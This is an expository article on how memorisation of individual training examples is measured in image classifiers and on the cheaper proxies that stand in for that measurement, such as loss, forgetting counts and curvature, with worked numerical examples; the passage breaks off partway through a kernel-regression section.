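# Cheap proxies for example difficulty and memorisation, and where they fail

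## What the memorisation score measures and why it is costly

An image classifier learns to name what a photograph shows by training on a large set of labelled photographs. Most of what it learns carries over to pictures outside that set, but it gets some labels right only because those exact pictures were in its training data. Machine-learning researchers call this memorisation. CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes, contains a clear case, a picture labelled "forest". *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) lists the predictions that neural networks make for it. Networks trained without the picture almost always called it a road, whether they had 20 layers or 110. A 110-layer network trained on the whole collection fits almost every training label, including this one. The other 49,999 pictures don't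 lead a network to "forest", so it must have learned the label from the picture itself.

Knowing which examples a model memorises helps researchers find wrong labels, study rare cases and judge what the model might leak about its training data. Measuring memorisation directly means training hundreds or thousands of models, so much of the work relies on proxies. These are quantities that take little compute, such as an example's loss during a single training run, and that tend to rise and fall with the direct measurement. How well a proxy can replace that measurement depends on what the measurement captures and how good it is.

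### The definition

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave what he believed was the first formal definition of memorising a label. Take a training procedure, a training set S and one example i from that set. Then:

memorisation score of i = Pr[a model trained on S gets i right] − Pr[a model trained on S without i gets i right]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive. The first probability is the example's in-sample accuracy, and the second is its held-out accuracy. The forest picture has an in-sample accuracy near 1 and a held-out accuracy near 0, so its score is close to 1. A picture of an ordinary sunflower that every model recognises, with or without training on it, scores 0. A picture that models get wrong either way also scores 0, because a model that never fits a label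 has not memorised it.

Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score passes a fixed constant such as 0.5. The score can in principle fall below zero, though he expects this to be rare with practical algorithms. Its average over a training set equals, in expectation and up to a negligible correction, the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. The gap alone cannot identify which examples a model memorised, as Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, but the per-example score can.

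Most measurements use the same few public image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour training photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 pixels square, also in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so only 500 images per class. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually process them at 224 pixels square. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes and smaller images. Fewer measurements use SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street.

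### Why an accurate classifier memorises

Feldman argues that a classifier must memorise some labels to be as accurate as possible on realistic data. He treats each class as a mixture of many small subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, contains numerous species, each photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, which statisticians call a long tail. Any training set of n examples will then contain singletons, examples that are the only one of their kind in the set. If a singleton comes from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of the data, more of its kind will probably appear at test time, so memorising its label improves accuracy. If it comes from a far rarer subpopulation, memorising it gains nothing. A learner with only one example cannot tell these cases apart, so the best policy is to memorise the label in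 both.

Feldman estimates how much error a model adds by not memorising singletons, the training examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i) and the training set has 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. With ten balanced classes, a model that guesses on singletons gets nine in ten of them wrong, which puts its error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error of around 15%. Feldman also proves that leaving singletons unfitted adds almost no error if no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The argument doesn't cover every wrong label either. When a mislabelled picture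 has many correctly labelled relatives in the training set, memorising its label is unnecessary and can do harm.

His model assumes a distribution of frequencies that nobody can check directly in a real dataset. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested one of its consequences instead. If memorising rare cases improves accuracy, some memorised training images should each help the model classify a few particular test images. They searched for pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and its presence raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. CIFAR-100 yielded 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. When they deleted the training images in these pairs and retrained, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the affected test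 images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

Some of this is an artefact of CIFAR-100, which contains many near-duplicate photographs. The pairs with the strongest effects (above 0.4) were almost always near-duplicates or shots from the same session. However, more than 80% of the effects were weaker than that, and those pairs mostly showed images that look alike without coming from the same set. The evidence for the long-tail account is good on these benchmarks, but it is less clear how far the theory applies beyond them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear whether related proofs extend to more typical datasets, and warns that memorising errors may hurt when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) instead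 extends the claimed benefit, reporting that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

A high score is ambiguous because the score measures how much the model depends on an example, but not whether that dependence is desirable. Feldman and Zhang found that their highest-scoring images were a mixture of atypical but correctly labelled pictures and outliers or mislabelled ones.

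### Estimating the score from random subsets

Computing the score directly from its definition means deleting one example, retraining many times, and repeating this for every other example. Estimating a probability to within a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 runs, so the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 would require about five million trained models.

Feldman and Zhang avoid this by leaving out many examples at once:

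1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a fresh model on it.
2. Repeat with a new draw each time.
3. Run every model on every training image, including the images its own draw left out, and record right or wrong.
4. For each image, take the share of correct answers among models whose draw included it, and subtract the share among models whose draw did not.

Each model now provides an observation for every example in the dataset. On CIFAR-100, a single run gives a "with" observation for the 35,000 images it trains on and a "without" observation for the other 15,000, so the number of models needed no longer grows with the number of examples.

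Lukasik and colleagues trained 400 models for each setting they studied. A given image is in the training subsets of about 280 of those models and absent from the other 120 or so. If 278 of the 280 models that trained on the image classify it correctly, and 30 of the 120 that did not, in-sample accuracy is 278/280, or 0.993, held-out accuracy is 30/120, or 0.25, and the estimated score is the difference, about 0.74. The standard error of the held-out accuracy is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 120), or 0.04, while that of the in-sample accuracy is about 0.005. Almost all the uncertainty therefore comes from the smaller group of models, and a fair range for this image's score is roughly 0.66 to 0.82.

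Feldman and Zhang also prove that, in general, the expected squared error for t models trained on 70% subsets is at most 1/(0.3t) + 1/(0.7t) plus a term that shrinks exponentially with t. For 400 models, this limits the typical error to about 0.11. The bound is much looser than the 0.04 above because the proof allows for the worst possible variance, and most images have far less.

Using 70% of the data is a compromise. Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to Feldman's original definition, in which only one example is missing, but they leave fewer models that trained without a given image. Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 models reached 72.3% test accuracy on 70% of the data, against 75.9% for a model trained on all of it. Because models trained on less data generalise less well, the estimates somewhat overstate how much a model trained on everything would memorise.

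Even with the shortcut, estimating the scores takes a lot of compute. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, using ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, for ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The supplemental material to *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* gives the running times. Each ImageNet model took 100 epochs (passes through the data) at about half an hour each on eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors. That is 50 hours per model and as much as 800,000 processor-hours for all 2,000, or about ninety years on one chip. CIFAR-100 took about four hours per model, or 16,000 processor-hours in all. Newer hardware cuts the hours, but the number of models stays the same, and every new architecture or dataset needs its own batch. Feldman and Zhang have published their scores, which is a large part of the reason later studies rely on ImageNet,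 CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster method, but it failed. They trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on each random subset. Training ran 720 times faster, but only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained. The frozen layers had already trained on every image, including those left out when the last layer was retrained. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the layers before the last one.

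### When the score reduces to held-out accuracy

Large networks usually interpolate, meaning that they classify every training example correctly. In-sample accuracy is then 1 for every image, and the definition collapses to:

memorisation score = 1 − held-out accuracy

In the worked example this gives 0.75 in place of 0.74. The identity fails when a network does not fit all its training data. Suppose a small network gets a difficult image right 30% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise. The image's memorisation score is 0.2, while 1 minus its held-out accuracy is 0.9. The image is hard, but the network has mostly not memorised it. Such cases are common in small models. For example, Lukasik and colleagues' 8-layer ResNet fits only 66% of CIFAR-100's training images.

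*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second compute-heavy measure based on held-out accuracy, the consistency score or C-score, to rank examples from regular to exceptional. The score is how often models classify an example correctly without training on it, averaged over many training-set sizes. Models need few similar training examples to classify a typical photograph of a chair correctly, but they may still misclassify an iron throne after training on nearly all the data.

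Computing this exactly for CIFAR-10 would mean training more than two trillion models, because it covers 50,000 images and nearly as many training-set sizes, with perhaps 1,000 repeats of each combination. Jiang and colleagues reused each model across many images, as Feldman and Zhang had, and used only nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. At 2,000 models per size, they still needed 18,000 models.

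The C-score runs in the opposite direction to the memorisation score, since a high value marks an easy example. It also ignores in-sample accuracy, so it does not distinguish a label that a model has memorised from one that the model never fitted. Averaging over training-set sizes can separate examples that score the same at a single size. Two images may both reach a held-out accuracy of 1 at 70% of the data, but if models trained on 10% of the data classify only one of them correctly, that image has the higher C-score. For ImageNet, where training nine batches of models was infeasible, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 ResNet-50s at the 70% size only. The C-score there is held-out accuracy, and for an interpolating network it carries the same information as the memorisation score.

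### Limits of the reference

Studies of proxies treat these scores as the truth, but the scores have faults of their own, most obviously noise. Jiang and colleagues checked how many models a stable CIFAR-10 ranking needs by comparing scores from smaller batches of models with an independent estimate. At a single subset size, it took 512 models to push the rank correlation above 0.95. Across all nine sizes, 64 models at each, or 576 in total, gave good agreement. Two full estimates from separate halves of their 18,000 models agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9996. A study that trains only a few hundred models per setting gets noisier scores, which lower the measured correlation of even a perfect proxy. Ties are another problem. With about 120 held-out models, an image's held-out accuracy can take only about 121 values, and many easy images share the highest one, so their order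 relative to each other is meaningless.

The score also depends on the training procedure, not just the example. Jiang and colleagues describe a photograph with a red lake and a purple forest, which most people would call an outlier but which might look ordinary to a model that works in greyscale. In practice, similar networks give similar scores. On CIFAR-10, the C-scores from an Inception network had rank correlations above 0.91 with those from ResNet-18, VGG-11 and VGG-16, all of them convolutional networks. Feldman and Zhang likewise found strong overlap between architectures on CIFAR-100, though the overlap shrank as the networks' accuracies diverged. Neither comparison included the newer attention-based designs. Network size also affects the score. Lukasik and colleagues show that one network may memorise a label that a larger network of the same family does not.

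The score's least intuitive limit is that it can miss memorised images that have duplicates. Suppose the forest picture appeared twice in the training set with the same label. If one copy were deleted, the network would still learn "forest" from the other, so held-out accuracy would stay near 1. Both copies would therefore score close to zero, although the network may depend entirely on the pair. The subset estimator reduces this effect only partly. About 70% of the models trained without one copy still have the other, so an image that would otherwise score 1 scores about 0.3. With two extra copies, it scores about 0.09. Usynin and colleagues relay the argument that this insensitivity suits the score's purpose, which is to find models' reliance on rare data. However, it makes the score a poor guide to whether a model will reproduce repeated material, a concern that mostly arises with generative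 models.

### Comparing two rankings

Most claims that a proxy works are stated as a Spearman correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the same items. It is the ordinary correlation between the items' ranks under the two scores. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose five images have memorisation scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and a proxy ranks them in the same order except that it swaps the top two. Two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A proxy that tends to fall as memorisation rises, such as the C-score, gives a negative correlation, and researchers usually flip the sign before reporting it.

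Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Cubing the five memorisation scores gives 0.73, 0.34, 0.06, 0.001 and 0. The new scores have a Spearman correlation of 1 with the old ones, but their average is 0.23 instead of 0.42, and one image falls from well above a cut-off of 0.25 to far below it.

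## How the cheap scores are computed

A proxy has a high Spearman correlation with the memorisation score if it ranks the training examples in a similar order, even if its values differ. One ordinary training run produces many numbers that might do this.

During training, a network works through the training set in random mini-batches, typically of 128 or 256 images. It gives each image a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability. The loss on an image is usually the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability of the image's own label. This is 0.05 when p is 0.95, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to lower the batch's average loss. A run on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 often lasts 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, so each image gets 200 predictions and losses. Most proxies reduce these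 to a single number per image.

### Loss and confidence

The simplest proxy is the final training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the trained network gives the image's label. A high value means that the network still fits the label poorly. Computing it takes one extra forward pass per image after the last epoch. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, estimate that a backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Scoring the whole training set therefore takes about a third as much computation as one epoch of training. Some researchers instead use 1 − p, called "in-confidence", which ranks the images identically because both quantities fall as p rises.

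Final loss is a weak proxy in an interpolating network, which has fitted every training example. By the end of training, p is close to 1 for both the forest picture and an ordinary sunflower, so the ranking depends on small differences between losses near zero. In a network too small to interpolate, the images with the highest final loss are ones it never fitted, and their memorisation scores are near 0.

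Averages over the whole run avoid part of this, because they keep a record of how the network got there. Jiang and colleagues average from the start of training up to the current epoch, which gave them steadier scores than any single epoch did. They use four quantities:

- **Mean confidence** is the average of p, the probability of the image's label.
- **Maximum confidence** is the average of the highest probability that the network gives to any class, whether or not that class is the label.
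- **Entropy** is the average of −Σ q ln q, where the sum runs over the classes and q is each class's probability. It is large when the network spreads its probability evenly and near 0 when it is sure of one class.
- **Binary accuracy** is the share of epochs in which the network's prediction matches the label.

High mean confidence, maximum confidence or binary accuracy indicates that the network learned an image early and so has probably not memorised it. High entropy indicates the opposite. Maximum confidence and entropy do not depend on the label, so if a network confidently classifies a forest picture as a road, the picture gets high maximum confidence and low entropy, as an easy picture would. These two scores can therefore work only to the extent that networks become confident about an image at about the time they start classifying it correctly.

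There are two ways to collect the readings. One is to save the probabilities that the network already computes when an image appears in a mini-batch. This requires only extra storage, but the readings come from slightly different weights for different images, and often from randomly cropped or mirrored copies. The other is to run the whole training set through the network at the end of each epoch. This measures every image under the same conditions, but increases the computation needed for training by up to a third.

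### Learning speed

Learning speed is computed from the same record of right and wrong answers, but researchers measure it in different ways. One of the measures in *Towards Memorization Estimation* is the first epoch in which the network classifies the image correctly. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses the training iteration from which the network classifies the image correctly until the end of the run. With either measure, a later value suggests memorisation.

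The choice between the first correct epoch and the epoch after which the network stays correct matters for images on which the network wavers. Ravikumar and colleagues give a 12-epoch example: wrong, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, right. The network first gets the image right in the fourth epoch but doesn't settle until the tenth. A lucky guess can make the first correct epoch early, and lucky guesses are common when there are only ten classes. The settling epoch is a stricter measure, but one late mistake can push it back by a hundred epochs, and nobody can compute it until training ends.

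*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) uses a third version, the point in training after which the network always predicts the same class for an image as it does at the end, right or wrong. If the network ends up classifying every training image correctly, this is also the point after which it always classifies each training image correctly. This version also works for images outside the training set, since it doesn't require the network to ever classify them correctly.

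### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted the slips themselves. They define a forgetting event as a change from right to wrong between one update of the weights and the next. Applying that definition literally would mean running the entire training set through the network after every update, or roughly 390 times per epoch with batches of 128 and 50,000 images. Their algorithm checks an image only when it is in the current mini-batch:

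1. Before training, set every image's previous result to "wrong" and its counter to zero.
2. Draw a mini-batch.
3. For each image in the batch, check whether the network classifies it correctly with its current weights.
4. If the previous result was "right" and the new one is "wrong", add one to the image's counter.
5. Store the new result as the previous result.
6. Update the weights on the batch and return to step 2.

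The check comes before the update, so it measures whether the network still classifies the image correctly about an epoch after last training on it. If the network starts misclassifying the image and recovers between two checks, the event isn't counted, so the count is a lower bound on the true number of events.

An image that the network never classifies correctly can't be forgotten, so its count stays at zero, the same as the easiest images. Toneva and colleagues therefore treat never-learnt images as forgotten infinitely often, which puts them at the top of the ranking. They call an image "unforgettable" only if the network learns it and never forgets it again. Assigning an infinite count is sensible for finding difficult and informative examples, which was their aim, but it makes the top of the ranking misleading as a proxy for memorisation, because the network has not memorised an image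 that it never fits.

The forgetting count is also coarse. In five training runs on CIFAR-10, 15,628 images (31% of the training set) were unforgettable every time. On MNIST the figure was 92%. The count can't rank these images, and Toneva and colleagues break the ties at random. Chance also affects low counts. When the researchers replaced the real weight updates with randomly shuffled ones of similar size, the network forgot most images less than once on average and none more than twice, so a count of one or two may mean little.

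The algorithm stores two small numbers per image and needs no extra passes. Toneva and colleagues still call it computationally demanding, because they wanted the ranking to choose training data, and getting one takes a training run. They found that the order was very stable after 75 of 200 epochs and reasonable after 25. Counts from a small network can also be used for a large one. On the same graphics processor, their ResNet-18 trained in two hours and a larger WideResNet in eight. Jiang and colleagues point out that the count builds up slowly for difficult images, because a network has to learn an image before it can forget it.

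### Cumulative sample loss

Ravikumar and colleagues argue that any score based on a threshold, such as the switch from wrong to right, is at the mercy of noise, since a network may learn an image in one epoch and lose it in the next. They illustrate this with two ImageNet photographs of peacocks. The loss on the easy one falls quickly and stays low. The loss on the hard one stays high for much longer, jumping about, before it too comes down. Adding up the loss over the whole run separates the two without a decision about when the network had "learned" either:

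cumulative sample loss of i = Σ ℓ(w_t, i), summed over t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

Here w_t is the network's weights at step t, ℓ is the loss and T is the number of steps. Formally, a step is one weight update. In practice, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), researchers record the loss at the end of each epoch and divide the sum by the number of epochs. This division doesn't change how the images rank. A high value suggests memorisation, and Ravikumar and colleagues prove a bound that links the two on average.

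Training computes the loss anyway, so they count it as needing no extra computation. They estimate that it takes four orders of magnitude less computation than the memorisation score, assuming that measuring memorisation directly requires training 10,000 models. Feldman and Zhang trained fewer than that for ImageNet and for CIFAR-100, so for either dataset the factor is a few thousand, which is still a large reduction.

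### One image over eight epochs

Take a problem with two classes and a run of eight epochs. With two classes, the network is right whenever the label's probability is above 0.5. Suppose the readings for one image are these:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Prediction | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |
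| Loss | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The network first classifies the image correctly at epoch 3, misclassifies it at epoch 4, and classifies it correctly from epoch 5 onward, so there is one forgetting event. It is right in five of the eight epochs, for a binary accuracy of 0.625. The probabilities add up to 4.75, so the mean confidence is 0.59. The losses add up to 5.67, or 0.71 per epoch, and the final loss is 0.05.

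The first epoch contributes 2.30 of the 5.67, about 41% of the total, while the last four epochs together contribute 13%. Because the loss is logarithmic, a probability of 0.1 gives more than three times the loss of a probability of 0.5. Cumulative loss therefore mostly reflects the times when the network was confidently wrong, which usually come early. By contrast, mean confidence rises by the same amount whether the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.8 to 0.9.

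On this image, the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9 at epoch 1 and the right class 0.9 at epoch 7. Maximum confidence and entropy each have the same value at both epochs, even though the predicted class has changed. Averaged over the run, maximum confidence is 0.77 and entropy is 0.49.

Proxies computed from one network's log can disagree about which of two images is harder. Suppose that the same network gives a second image's label a probability of 0.45 for four epochs and then 0.9 for the other four. The second image is harder than the first by binary accuracy, which is lower (0.5), by first success, which is later (epoch 5), and by final loss, which is higher (0.11). But it is easier by mean confidence, which is higher (0.68), by summed loss, which is lower (3.62), and by forgetting events, of which it has none. The date of final success is epoch 5 for both.

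### How the loss responds to changes in the image

Some proxies can't be computed from the log alone. A network's loss on an image is a function of the pixel values, so one can calculate how it would change if the pixels changed slightly. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) measures how sharply the loss curves around each training image. The idea is that the loss will be steeply curved around an image that doesn't follow the pattern of similar images, because the network has to bend its learned function to fit it.

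The Hessian, H, fully describes curvature using a table of second derivatives, with one row and one column per pixel value. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so H has more than nine million entries per image, and computing it for 50,000 images in every epoch is infeasible. Garg and colleagues need only the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are the curvatures along H's principal directions, and squaring them stops upward and downward bends from cancelling out. A standard method gives this sum without computing all of H. If v is a random list of +1s and −1s, the average squared length of Hv equals the sum.

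For example, with two pixels, H might have rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, whose squares sum to 10. When v is (1, 1), Hv is (3, 3), with a squared length of 18. When v is (1, −1), Hv is (1, −1), with a squared length of 2. The other two possible choices of v give the same squared lengths. The average is 10, which matches the sum of the squared eigenvalues, but any single draw is far off, so the method averages over several.

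Even Hv doesn't require H, because it is approximately the change in the gradient when the image moves a small step h in the direction v, divided by h. The procedure for one image in one epoch is therefore:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Draw a random v and add h times v to the image, which shifts every pixel value by h up or down.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted image.
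4. Take the difference between the two gradients and square its length.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for n draws and average.

Garg and colleagues found that h = 0.001 and n = 10 worked best. They leave out the division by h, which is the same for every image, and average the result over all epochs.

That last average is essential because the curvature around training images rises at first and then falls. On CIFAR-100 the network began to overfit around epoch 20, and the average curvature started to drop as overfitting increased. Garg and colleagues trace the drop to the cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero. Even after the network classifies every image correctly, training keeps raising its confidence until small changes in the pixels barely affect its output. Curvature measured only at the last epoch would therefore be low even for thoroughly memorised images. The decline is much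 stronger without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, so the score depends on the training settings as well as the image.

Curvature takes the most compute of these proxies. Ravikumar and colleagues calculate that training while also computing curvature takes 3.7 times as much compute as plain training with n = 2, and 14 times as much with n = 10. Measuring curvature only in some epochs reduces this, and Garg and colleagues measured it every fourth epoch on ImageNet.

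Cumulative sample gradient uses the first derivative of the loss with respect to the input instead of the second. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues sum this gradient over the course of training in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, a 2026 conference paper. The backward pass already computes gradients back to the first layer, and extending them to the pixels takes only one more step, so the overhead is negligible. A high total suggests that the model has memorised the example.

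During training these gradients rise, peak and decline, and the overall size of the network's weights follows the same timing, so the paper stops training when the weights reach their peak size. The resulting score is about 10 times faster to compute than cumulative loss and 140 times faster than curvature. Cumulative loss adds no computation to a training run, so the tenfold gain presumably comes from the shorter run. That gain only helps someone who doesn't need a fully trained network, since training one means finishing the run anyway.

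The earlier paper on cumulative loss also defines learning time using the input gradient. At each step it takes the average squared length of the gradient so far, and it counts the image as learned at the first step where this average falls below a threshold, which is the average over the whole dataset. Ravikumar and colleagues admit that this definition is not intuitive, but they adopt it because it makes their proofs tractable. Their "learning time" therefore differs from the epoch at which the network starts to get an image right.

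### Prediction depth

Prediction depth is measured in layers rather than epochs. After each layer, a network represents an image as a list of numbers. Baldock and colleagues place a simple classifier, or probe, at the input, after successive layers and after the output. For a given image, each probe finds the 30 training images with the most similar lists at that point and predicts their most common label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the probe's prediction matches the network's final answer and all later probes match it too.

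Suppose a network classifies an image as a cat, and the probes from the input onwards predict dog, dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat. Counting the input as layer 0, the prediction depth is 4, because every probe from layer 4 onwards predicts "cat". Layer 2 is too early because the probe at layer 3 predicts "dog". If all the probes predict "cat", the depth is 0. In a ResNet-18, images with a depth of 0 looked typical of their class, while images whose prediction settled only at the output were mislabelled or visually confusing.

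A high depth means that the early layers group the image with images from other classes and the network separates it only near the end. The calculation needs only one trained network, but a naive neighbour search over 50,000 images takes 2.5 billion comparisons per probe, and a ResNet-18 has about ten probes. The choice of 30 neighbours matters little, since the probes' accuracy hardly differed with 3 or 10.

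### Holdout retraining

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot proposed holdout retraining in 2019. Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, compute it like this. They take a finished network, record its class probabilities for each training image, and then continue training it on images that it has never seen, such as the test set. Afterwards they record the probabilities for the original images again and measure how far they have moved. The measure is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for old probabilities p and new probabilities q is

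Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q), summed over the classes

The image discussed earlier had a final probability of 0.95. If further training moves this to 0.9, the score is 0.04, and if it moves to 0.4, the score is 1.84. A high score indicates that the prediction depended on continued training on that image. Predictions for typical images change little because the new data contains similar images. The formula doesn't involve the label, so a wrong prediction that becomes right scores as high as a right prediction that becomes wrong.

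Unlike proxies that average over epochs, holdout retraining doesn't need a record of the original training run. Anyone with a model's weights, its training images and some unseen labelled data can use the method, even if somebody else trained the model.

A related score, the second-split forgetting time of Maini and colleagues, is computed by splitting the original data. In Ravikumar and colleagues' implementation, a network trains on half of the training set and then on the other half, and each image from the first half is scored by how soon the network starts to misclassify it during the second stage. The halves then swap roles. Early forgetting suggests memorisation. The procedure roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

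### Running times

Zhao and Triantafillou timed six of these proxies on two combinations of data and network. The percentages are the extra time as a share of the time needed to train the network once from scratch, which was about 7 minutes for the ResNet-18 and a little under 1 hour 45 minutes for the ResNet-50.

| Proxy | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73 s (17%) | 509 s (8%) |
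| Maximum confidence | 84 s (20%) | 549 s (9%) |
| Entropy | 116 s (27%) | 734 s (12%) |
| Binary accuracy | 72 s (17%) | 441 s (7%) |
| Holdout retraining | 69 s (16%) | 209 s (3%) |
| Input loss curvature | 844 s (197%) | 15,143 s (243%) |

Their percentages imply that computing the memorisation scores took about 4.7 days in the smaller setting and close to 240 days in the larger one. The differences between proxies are small by comparison. Even curvature, which takes more than four hours on CIFAR-100, takes less than a thousandth as long as the scores it stands in for.

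### The missing half of the definition

All the procedures above compute their scores from a network that has trained on the image in question, so none of them measures held-out accuracy, the second term of the memorisation score. This is a serious omission for an interpolating network, because all the differences between its memorisation scores come from that term.

Two images can both produce the eight-epoch trace above and have very different memorisation scores. Suppose one is an ordinary picture of its class with an unusual background, and networks that never trained on it get it right 90% of the time. The other has a wrong label, which networks that never trained on it give 5% of the time. If both images have an in-sample accuracy of 1, their memorisation scores are 0.1 and 0.95, but every proxy computed from the trace gives them the same value. Repeating the run with new starting weights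 would make the averages steadier, but it would not show how networks label the image when it is left out of training.

Forgetting counts include one held-out prediction per image in each run, because the algorithm first checks each image before the network has trained on it. But at that point the network has trained for less than one epoch, so this prediction is very weak evidence of what a fully trained network would do without the image.

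Holdout retraining scores an image from the original training set, so it isn't another exception. Only the additional data is new to the network, which may retain much of what it learned from the image.

Prediction depth can be measured on held-out images as well as training images, but doing both for every image requires training many networks. Baldock and colleagues trained 250, each on a random 90% of the data, so that every image was held out from about 25 of them. For some images, depth differed greatly between networks that had trained on the image and networks that had not. Birds photographed in flight against a blue sky had a low depth when held out, because the networks classified them as aeroplanes in early layers, and a high depth in training, because they were hard to group with other birds. Ostriches showed the reverse pattern. Networks that had trained on them grouped them with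 other birds in early layers, while networks that had not settled on a prediction only in late layers and were likely to be wrong. An ostrich can therefore look easy by its training depth even though the network gets it right largely because it trained on it.

It isn't obvious why a score computed during training would predict a held-out one, which is why Jiang and colleagues call the connection nontrivial. Their explanation is that images that resemble one another and share a label push the weights in similar directions, so a network learns them quickly. If one of these images were left out of training, the network would still learn to classify it correctly from the others. On this account, fast learning and high held-out accuracy have a common cause, the presence of similar images in the training set. But a network with enough capacity may also learn an image quickly without similar images,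 and the training log looks the same in both cases.

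## Proofs that link the proxies to memorisation

The proxies may work because similar images push the weights in similar directions. *Explaining Memorization and Generalization* (Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee, 2020) studied this idea, called the coherent-gradients hypothesis, as a reason why networks that could memorise everything still generalise.

This argument for why the proxies track memorisation is only plausible for real networks, but it is exact for kernel regression, a simpler kind of model.

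### An exactly solvable example

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are. When gradient descent corrects a kernel model's prediction on x, it also shifts the prediction on x′ in proportion to k(x, x′). The value k(x, x) therefore determines how strongly the model responds to an error on x. A neural network behaves the same way over one small step, with k(x, x′) equal to the inner product of the two examples' gradients. These values change during training.

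Start with a model that predicts 0 everywhere, give each training point a label of +1 or −1, and reduce the squared error by gradient descent in very small steps. Let y be the list of labels, K the table of kernel values between training points, and r(t) the list of errors that remain at time t. Then

r(t) = e^(−Kt) y

The solution splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix, and without a penalty on the weights it ends up fitting the training data exactly. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) uses both facts to derive learning curves for large datasets.

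Since the finished model fits every label, the counterpart of the memorisation score is the leave-one-out error, which is the error on a point after training on all the others. A standard formula gives it without retraining:

leave-one-out error of i = (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

The following example illustrates these equations with made-up numbers. Suppose two similar points both have label 1, and their kernel value is 0.9 with each other and 1 with themselves. Each point's error shrinks through its own corrections (1) and its neighbour's (0.9), so it falls as e^(−1.9t). The squared error summed over training is 1/(2 × 1.9), or about 0.26. If one point is left out, the model fits the other and predicts 0.9 for the missing one, so the leave-one-out error is 0.1.

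A point with no similar neighbours is learned only from its own corrections. Its error falls as e^(−t) and its cumulative squared loss is 0.5. A model trained without it still predicts 0 there, so the leave-one-out error is 1. If two similar points have opposite labels, each one's corrections undo most of the other's. Each point's error then falls only as e^(−0.1t), and its cumulative squared loss is 5. A model trained without one of them predicts −0.9 where the label is 1, so the leave-one-out error is 1.9.

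The table also includes two cases of "faint" points, whose kernel value with themselves, k(x, x), is 0.2. In a linear model on pixels, k(x, x) is the sum of the squared pixel values, so reducing an image's contrast to about 45% reduces k(x, x) to a fifth. The two points in the faint pair have a kernel value of 0.18 with each other, so relative to their size they are as similar as the ordinary pair.

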